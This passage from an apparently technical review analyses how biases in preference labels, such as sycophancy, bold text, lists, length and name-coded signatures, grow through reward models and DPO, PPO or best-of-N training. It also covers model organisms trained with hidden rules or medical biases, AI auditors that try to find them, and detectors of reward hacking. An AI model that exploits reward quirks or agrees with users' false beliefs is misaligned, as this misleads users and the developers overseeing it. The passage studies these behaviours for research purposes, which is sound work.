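| Penalty strength β | Marked share, starting from 50% | Marked share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses the same formula to calculate how much a small bias in the labels can grow in the policy. With β at 0.1, the earlier example's shift in the labels from 50% to 53% would move the policy from 50% to 77%.

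Xiao and colleagues point out that the policy's preference between two answers matches the reward model's only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. They treat any other outcome as a bias because it misrepresents how opinion is divided. That standard is sensible for matters of taste, but training should ideally not change how often the policy uses an irrelevant marker. The 60% describes choices between two answers, not how often the policy should use the marker.

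### When does training increase agreement?

Shapira and colleagues extend this reasoning to sycophancy, where the policy can agree with a user's false belief or correct it in many different ways. Their measure of bias in the labels, the mixed-pair bias statistic, averages the labellers' log-odds over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response from the starting model:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

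Here P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing response. A perfectly fitted reward model has an average score gap of B, so it scores the agreeing response higher on average exactly when B is positive.

Whether the policy then becomes more sycophantic depends on the whole distribution of scores. Their result can be written as

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r / β) over agreeing responses) / (average of exp(r / β) over correcting responses)

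where r is a response's score. Agreement increases when the top average is larger. If the penalty is strong, this comes down to which group has the higher average score, and so to the sign of B. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring responses count for more and can reverse the result.

In a case adapted from one of their counterexamples, the policy agrees half the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. Most correcting responses (99%) score 0, but the other 1% are excellent and score 3. Agreement rises from 50% to 70% when β is 1, but falls to 0.5% when β is 0.2, because the policy then learns to give the excellent corrections almost every time. Best-of-16 sampling would raise agreement to 92%, since 16 samples rarely include an excellent correction. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on how the developer uses it.

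Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the responses rank. Shapira and colleagues show that it increases agreement when agreeing responses are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, even if they score only slightly higher than the others.

They also argue that a policy confident in its own knowledge barely changes, because it produces few responses of the other kind for training to reinforce. This holds under mild optimisation, but with β at 0.05, the 0.41-point gap would raise a response's probability from 1% to 97%.

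Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model, as in their earlier result, and also that training reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately. Real PPO can reinforce only the responses it samples, so it might never find the excellent corrections. Because the theory assumes a faithful reward model, it shows that policy training is enough to make a bias grow, but not that real reward models are faithful.

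### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on factual questions. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and compared the two groups' average scores.

Agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most of them. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling with a different language model. Larger values of N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the earlier scores had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where they had favoured correction. This supports the prediction about optimisation. The prompts had been split using another model's responses, so the result doesn't just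 repeat the earlier measurement.

The experiment did not measure the labels used to train the reward models, so it can't show that a preference for agreement came from the labellers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects human preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, but their evidence for this claim is theoretical. The scores may also partly reflect style. To produce agreeing responses, the researchers told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made the responses sound more confident.

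They also found that a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its starting model. However, the PPO-trained model was an existing public model, and the reward model used to train it may have had different preferences from the three they tested.

### Bold text and lists after DPO and PPO

*From Lists to Emojis* follows planted biases from the labels into the policy. The researchers used four reward models. One was trained on data without formatted pairs, and the other three were trained with added list pairs, bold pairs or both.

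The first experiment used offline DPO, in which the policy writes all its training answers before training begins. Llama-3-8B-it wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the one trained without formatted pairs. Bold text increased more when bold pairs were added to the reward model's training data.

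The paper concludes that removing formatted pairs from the data is not enough to remove the bias. But the reward model trained without them preferred lists in only 51% of matched pairs, which is no measurable preference. Lists may instead have become more common because they accompanied the policy's better answers, as the keyword did in *Alignment Tampering*. Stripping the formatting from answers before scoring them would test this. If lists still became more common, the reward model's preference for formatting could not be the cause.

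Best-of-N sampling with the reward model biased towards both formats raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, given that the reward model had preferred each format in at least 80% of matched pairs. Differences in quality probably outweighed a small formatting bonus in many cases, and for some prompts, all five or ten sampled answers may have used the same format.

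The researchers then switched to a starting model that used much less formatting and compared offline DPO with two online methods, in which the policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. Iterative DPO generated these answers in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and PPO generated them continuously.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
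| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Both online methods, PPO and iterative DPO, increased bold text far more than offline DPO did. For lists, iterative DPO was clearly ahead of offline DPO, but PPO's two-point lead could be due to chance if the test used the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

The paper attributes the difference to exploration, since online methods can keep finding answers that exploit the reward model. After one round, iterative DPO indeed produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with three times as many prompts. But the penalties for drift also differed. Iterative DPO penalized drift from the latest model rather than the original one, so in the ideal case three rounds with β at 0.1 allow as much change as one run with β at 0.033. PPO began with a penalty of 0.01, a tenth of the value for DPO. Weaker penalties may therefore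 explain some of the extra formatting.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the planted pairs. The paper reports two other policies that started from the same model but used reward models trained on larger, ordinary preference datasets. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as the planted pairs did.

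### When DPO learns directly from the labels

If DPO trains on the original labels, there is no separate reward model to inspect. DPO's implicit score is β times the log of the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability, so a large change in the policy can correspond to a modest learned preference.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ended each response with a signature whose first name signalled gender and race. To plant a bias, they had 60 simulated annotators label pairs of responses with a known average bias towards woman-coded and Black-coded names. Before DPO, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters signed with names from each group about equally often. Afterwards, it gave woman-coded names a probability of 96% and Black-coded names a probability of 99%.

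In pairs that differed only in the name, the labels had favoured the Black-coded name about 67% of the time. A reward model that copied the labels perfectly would still produce the rise to 99% with β at about 0.15, and with β at 0.1, a common choice, it would take the policy to 99.9%. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model failed to copy the labels.

The label rate alone can't explain how far each preference grew, though. The annotators were more consistent about gender than about race, so the labels should have favoured woman-coded names more strongly than Black-coded ones. Yet DPO shifted the odds further towards Black-coded names, both in this policy and in one with 8 billion parameters.

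Ferrara and colleagues found a larger contrast in labels from real annotators. In the MultiPref dataset, labels favoured longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting at about the same rate, 73%. DPO lengthened the smaller policy's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, but the policy's use of Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers adjusted the Markdown rate for length, which excluded formatting that came with longer answers and explains part of the contrast.

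A policy can also exaggerate a preferred feature far beyond any response in its training data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The average number of headings in its answers rose from 5.9 to 81.1, until nearly every word was a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. Training the model only to imitate the three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4.

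The labels show that three headings are better than two, but not how many are too many. A score that rises with every heading fits the labels perfectly, and a policy that maximises this score will keep adding headings. Because the labels were unanimous, they put no upper limit on the bonus, so this extreme result doesn't show that DPO learned a stronger preference than the labels justified.

### Which measurements separate the stages?

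The labels and the final policy are not enough to tell where the bias grew. The table shows three ways labels that favour a marker 60% of the time could lead to the same policy, assuming ideal training.

| Preference in the labels | Average choice probability in the reward model | Penalty strength β | Marker frequency in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.09 | 50% → 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.18 | 50% → 90% |
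| 60% | 75% | 0.50 | 50% → 90% |

The reward model weakened the preference in the top row, copied it in the middle row and amplified it in the bottom row. To distinguish these cases, a study needs the conditional rate in the labels, adjusted for quality if the marker is correlated with it, and the reward model's average choice probability on matched pairs. It also needs the marker's frequency in the policy's answers to the same prompts before and after training. A matched-pair win rate can't replace the choice probability, because the win rate could be 100% in all three rows.

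The scale of the scores matters too. Doubling every score has the same effect on PPO as halving β. A reward model that scores on a larger scale will therefore change the policy more, even if it gives the marker no more weight relative to quality. Best-of-N sampling is unaffected, because the ranking stays the same.

Each of the experiments above lacks part of this evidence. *From Lists to Emojis* reports win rates but not score gaps, and gives no win rate for the reward model trained on the most bold pairs. Shapira and colleagues measured scores and policies but not the labels behind them. Ferrara and colleagues measured the labels and the policy, but summarised the implicit scores by how accurately they predicted labels, which doesn't show how strong the preference was.

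Researchers also need to control for growth unrelated to the planted bias. They can train a second reward model on neutral labels and repeat the policy training with the same starting model, prompts and penalty. The difference between the two policies is the effect of the planted labels. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) makes a similar comparison by correcting a reward model before using it to label pairs for DPO. In its example answers, DPO with the original reward model increased length, bold text and the number of paragraphs. With the corrected model, the number of paragraphs rose only from five to six for Gemma 2 and did not increase for Llama 3.

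## What do planted biases reveal about natural ones?

If a reward model trained on planted labels favours a marker, and an otherwise identical one trained on the original labels doesn't, the planted labels caused the preference. Labels of this kind, at this dose, are therefore enough to produce this bias in this pretrained network. But a similar bias in another reward model may have a cause other than its labels.

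An experimenter could plant a preference for the word "AI" in a reward model by flipping labels towards responses that contain it. In *Alignment Tampering*, the reward model learned to favour the word because it appeared in the better answers, even though the judge disliked the word itself. The two reward models could have the same preference for different reasons.

To trace a natural bias, researchers have to change the data or the network that produced it. *From Lists to Emojis* planted pairs to show that labels can create a preference for lists, but it had to delete the formatted pairs in UltraFeedback to trace the natural preference to them.

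### Copying a marker but exaggerating length

A reward model can learn the correct bonus for a planted marker and still amplify a natural preference for length. Suppose an experimenter uses the existing labels to place a marker so that responses with it win 60% of the pairs in which only one response has it. That win rate corresponds to a bonus of 0.41 points, and the network learns exactly that bonus.

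Suppose the labellers also add 0.41 points for length, the longer response is correct in 75% of pairs, and labellers pick the correct response 90% of the time when both are equally long. The longer response then wins 73% of pairs. If the network can't recognise correct answers, the length bonus that best fits these labels is 1.01 points, two and a half times what the labellers gave for length itself. The network fits the labels as well for length as for the marker, but its length bonus includes some of the labellers' preference for correct answers because length is correlated with correctness, and the marker isn't correlated with anything else they reward.

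### How markers differ from natural features

A fixed phrase is very easy to detect, which can affect how much a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data with two features and separately varied how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. They compared each network's reliance on the easier feature with that of the best possible classifier. When the harder feature predicted 90% of labels and the easier one 85%, networks relied too much on the easier one if its signal was 64 times larger. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias, and deeper networks were more biased.

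These were small classifiers, but like reward models, they were deep nonlinear networks. Results from a planted phrase may therefore overstate how readily a reward model would learn a subtler preference, such as one for flattery. This matters less for length, which is probably also easy to detect.

Corrections that work on a planted phrase may also fail on subtler biases. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separated, for example, padded answers from concise ones. Removing it reduced biases related to length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty. The same method did not work well on sycophancy or on preferences for the style of particular language models. A bias toward a planted phrase is probably more like length bias than sycophancy in how well this method removes it.

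Researchers can also plant a marker that is unrelated to quality, which is rare among natural features. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that a feature's relation to quality matters once a policy trains on the scores. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on scores from an AI judge, and added a fixed bonus for one planted feature per run, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. It generally learned sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers early in training. In two runs, the odds of the feature appearing were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and exploitation began after 460 and 478 steps. In the two runs where the odds were slightly higher in good answers,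 it began after 68 and 116 steps. But the planted feature in both slow runs was self-praise, so something else about self-praise may explain the delay.

Planted markers are often rare, and some designs give them no counterexamples. By contrast, length differs in almost every pair, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the human preference for it is consistent but modest, with the lengths of chosen and rejected responses overlapping heavily. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models resisted misleading patterns in sentence classification by generalising from a small number of counterexamples, but did as badly as models trained from scratch when counterexamples were scarce. A planted bias without counterexamples removes this protection, so it may make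 a reward model look easier to bias than it would be with natural data.

A pretrained network is unlikely to be biased for or against a nonsense word, but it may already have a bias about a natural feature. Christian and colleagues found that, before any reward training, Llama and Gemma already differed in the probabilities they gave to words about achievement and relationships. The reward models built on them differed in the same direction.

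The bonus a network starts with can change what a short experiment appears to show. Suppose the labels favour both a marker and length 60% of the time, and the network starts with a bonus of zero for the marker and one point for length. After three training steps of size 1, the bonus would be 0.23 points for the marker and 0.68 for length. A bonus of 0.41 would match the labels for each, so the marker bias would look weakened and the length bias amplified, even though the labels and training were the same for both.

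Researchers disagree about how long an inherited bias lasts. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), a study of image models, found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could counteract one. It suggests that other researchers reached a different conclusion because they froze some of the network's layers during fine-tuning.

A planted rule usually applies equally to all prompts and people, but human preferences vary. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined how much length raised people's ratings of AI responses. Length raised ratings less among participants who had more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations. For each standard deviation increase in those requests, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in length fell by 0.78 rating points.

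Suppose labellers choose the longer response 80% of the time when the user wants an explanation and 40% of the time when the user asks for a fact, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds will learn a 60% preference for the longer response on both. It will understate the labellers' preference for longer explanations and reverse their preference for shorter factual answers. Planting a 60% preference on every prompt could not reveal either error.

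Research on labelling errors gives a similar reason for caution. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites evidence that errors in a popular real-world dataset depended on the item, and notes that some methods do considerably worse on such errors than on evenly spread ones. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that errors make learning hardest when they depend on an item's features. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) applies this idea to preference labels by letting the probability of a flip depend on the pair's content.

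A natural preference may also be partly legitimate. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as the director's name in a film review, from features that a model needs but shouldn't rely on alone. Balancing the data works for irrelevant features, but it doesn't make performance independent of a feature the model needs, and removing such a feature from the model's representation significantly hurts performance. Length is often a needed feature, because an answer can be too short to cover the question. So even if removing a planted marker doesn't hurt performance, removing a preference for length might.

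### Does the planting method damage the model?

Researchers can plant the same bias in several ways, and the choice may affect what they find when they study the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested this on language models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour, often to check whether a method can detect it.

The paper argues that an organism should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities and otherwise resemble its base model. The researchers measured abilities with a knowledge test and a chat benchmark, and used two measures of naturalness:

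- **Reasoning:** An AI judge saw a few labelled examples from the organism and its base model, then tried to tell which had written other solutions to maths problems. Accuracy near 50% means that the two are indistinguishable.
- **Internal activity:** The researchers averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the start of 10,000 web passages and translated it into candidate words. If many of these words relate to the planted behaviour, the training has left an obvious trace.

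The researchers first examined 80 published model organisms built on Gemma 2 2B. Each followed a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had planted the rules with supervised fine-tuning. On a scale where the base model scores 100%, these organisms scored 86% for chat quality and 47% for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO on the same rules significantly improved both scores.

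The researchers then tested how well an AI agent could infer each rule using nine interpretability tools. The logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and chat scores had risen most. Across the 19 organisms in another published collection, its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge score.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. Among organisms that showed the bias reliably, those trained with DPO kept more of their medical accuracy than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Adding ordinary chat data, which other researchers had recommended to make organisms more natural, made the organisms' reasoning easier to tell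 apart from the base model's in all six comparisons. The organisms picked up the chat data's style, such as its bullet points.

An AI auditor then tried to identify the planted bias in 163 of these organisms. It succeeded most often with the race bias and least often with the age bias. Without interpretability tools, it did better on organisms that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The number of bias-related words an interpretability tool produced also correlated with the ability scores, positively with medical accuracy for the race bias (0.49) and negatively with chat quality for the gender bias (−0.40).

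The retraining experiment kept the rules the same, so it is good evidence that the planting method changes a model's abilities and reasoning. The evidence that these changes affect audits is weaker. It is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and the 163 organisms are not independent cases, because they came from sweeps over training settings for only three biases. The correlations also differ in direction, so it is hard to predict whether a damaged organism will make an audit too easy or too hard.

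The organisms were language models, but reward-model experiments could have the same problem. Flipping labels, inserting a phrase and adding near-identical pairs could all produce the same bonus for a marker while damaging the reward model's judgment of quality in different ways. Researchers could check for this by comparing each reward model that has a planted bias with its control that doesn't, looking at accuracy, the spread of scores and the ranking of responses without the marker.

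### What do reward models memorise from natural data?

Natural preference data contains many exceptions to any simple rule, so it can show how reward models handle them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two collections of human preferences: PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and Community, with 137,000. For each collection, they trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on 25 different subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. This allowed them to calculate

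memorisation = P(human choice), pair in training − P(human choice), pair held out

where P(human choice) is the average probability that the reward models gave to the response the person chose. A high value means that the reward models got the pair right mainly because they had trained on it.

The reward models tended to memorise clear-cut pairs, and the best predictor of memorisation was how strongly the user preferred the chosen response. An ideal reward model would instead memorise close calls, where general rules don't help much. Training on a clear-cut pair made the reward models much more confident about it, but they were not much better at recognising clear-cut pairs they had not seen. For PRISM, the training objective included the strength of each preference, which may have encouraged this, but reward models trained on Community, where this information was not directly available,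 showed a similar pattern.

The reward models also learned features of the datasets. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models' predictions depended strongly on which one had written a response. In Community, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

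The reward models did better on unseen pairs when the longer or more complex response had won, and when the winner complied with the user's request. When a shorter response or a refusal had won, they did well only if they had trained on the pair. In PRISM, some of the most heavily memorised pairs had a one-word winning response. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models overgeneralise simple differences, such as those in length or compliance, and memorise the exceptions.

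But faithful copying could produce the same pattern. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly the 60% preference for longer responses in its labels, and training on a pair raises the probability it gives the human choice to 90%. Memorisation is then 30 points when the longer response won (from 60% to 90%) and 50 points when the shorter one won (from 40% to 90%). The exceptions, where the shorter response won, score higher even though the model learned the general preference exactly. To show overgeneralisation, researchers would also have to compare the model's average prediction on held-out pairs with how often the longer response won.

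The memorisation results also raise the question of whether reward models generalise from counterexamples. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models do, but a reward model that memorises counterexamples might correct its scores on those pairs and keep the same preference everywhere else. The mixed list experiment suggested earlier could test this if the researchers measured the preference on new pairs.

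### Why plant a bias at all?

The best argument for planting biases is that researchers know which ones are present, so they can calibrate their measurements against them. With natural data, they can check the biases a method reports but not the ones it misses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained a language model to describe what a reward model rewards, then tested each description in two ways. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. For one reward model, 48% of the descriptions from the best version of the trained model passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. These tests can't show how many of the reward model's preferences the descriptions left out, but a set of planted preferences could.

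Christian and colleagues planted a bias to help them choose a measure of how two language models differ in the words they favour. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to favour ten words related to authority, then checked which of several measures best recovered those words. They applied the best measure to unmodified models and found that Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love", relative to Gemma, in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

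Wang, Hao and colleagues used their planted judge biases to test methods for detecting when a policy starts to exploit a reward. Because they recorded the judge's score with and without the planted bonus, they could define when exploitation began in each run. Their best detector was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. Simpler monitors that evaluated each training step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six.

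Calibration on one kind of bias may not carry over to another. Min and colleagues found that influence scores detected planted length flips better than planted sycophancy flips, so a test on length alone would have overstated how well the method works. A fairer test would include several planted biases that differ in how easy they are to detect and how closely they follow quality.

### Combining planting, neutralising and different networks

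Planting a bias shows what training does to a known preference, and neutralising the labels shows whether a natural bias depends on them. A stronger design would use both methods with several pretrained networks.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether human-like reasoning errors in language models, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number, come from pretraining or from instruction data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. Across 32 biases, the fine-tuned models grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by dataset, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. The same pattern appeared in existing models built on Llama 2 and Mistral.

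This result depends on how much the two datasets differed in the biases they taught, which the researchers didn't control, so it doesn't show that pretraining generally matters more than data. A dataset with a strong planted bias might have reversed it. Pretraining and data can also both matter in the same reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, even after accounting for the source of their training data. It also reports that reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured Tulu models' responses more than reward models trained on Skywork data did.

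To study a natural length bias, researchers could train reward models on the original data, on a copy with the length bias neutralised, and on versions of both with a planted bias added. The planted pairs would contain equally good responses of different lengths, with the longer one winning at a known rate, so length could not be a proxy for quality in those pairs. The researchers would train several pretrained networks on each of the four versions and measure the average score gap between longer and shorter responses in new matched pairs.

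Suppose the first network gives longer responses 0.4 points after training on the original data. Planting raises the bonus that the labels justify by another 0.4 points, and neutralising removes whatever length preference the labels taught this network. Each possible origin predicts a different set of results:

| Origin of the natural bias | Original | Neutralised | Original, planted | Neutralised, planted |
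|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers like length, and training copies this | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Length stands in for quality | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Training doubles a 0.2-point preference in the labels | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| The pretrained network already favoured length | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Neither planting nor neutralising a bias is enough on its own to explain a natural one. Planting raises the bonus by 0.4 points whether the natural bias came from the labellers or the pretrained network, so it can't identify the source. Neutralising can't show whether training copied the labellers' preference or doubled it, because the bonus falls to zero in either case.

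The first two rows are identical, so telling them apart requires a second network that is better at judging quality. This network should learn about the same length bonus as the first if labellers like length, but a smaller one if length stands in for quality. In the second case, it might learn a bonus of 0.2 points from the original data and a penalty of 0.2 points from the neutralised data, because balancing the pairs subtracts the same 0.4 points for both networks. If the bias came from pretraining, the two networks could differ by a similar amount in all four columns, and planting would raise the bonus equally in both.

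Real biases probably have several origins, so the results would often fall between those described in the rows. The planted pairs would have to resemble ordinary ones, or a network might learn to favour length only in pairs that look artificial.

With three networks and three seeds, this design requires 36 reward models. That is realistic for small networks, since Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of their two datasets.
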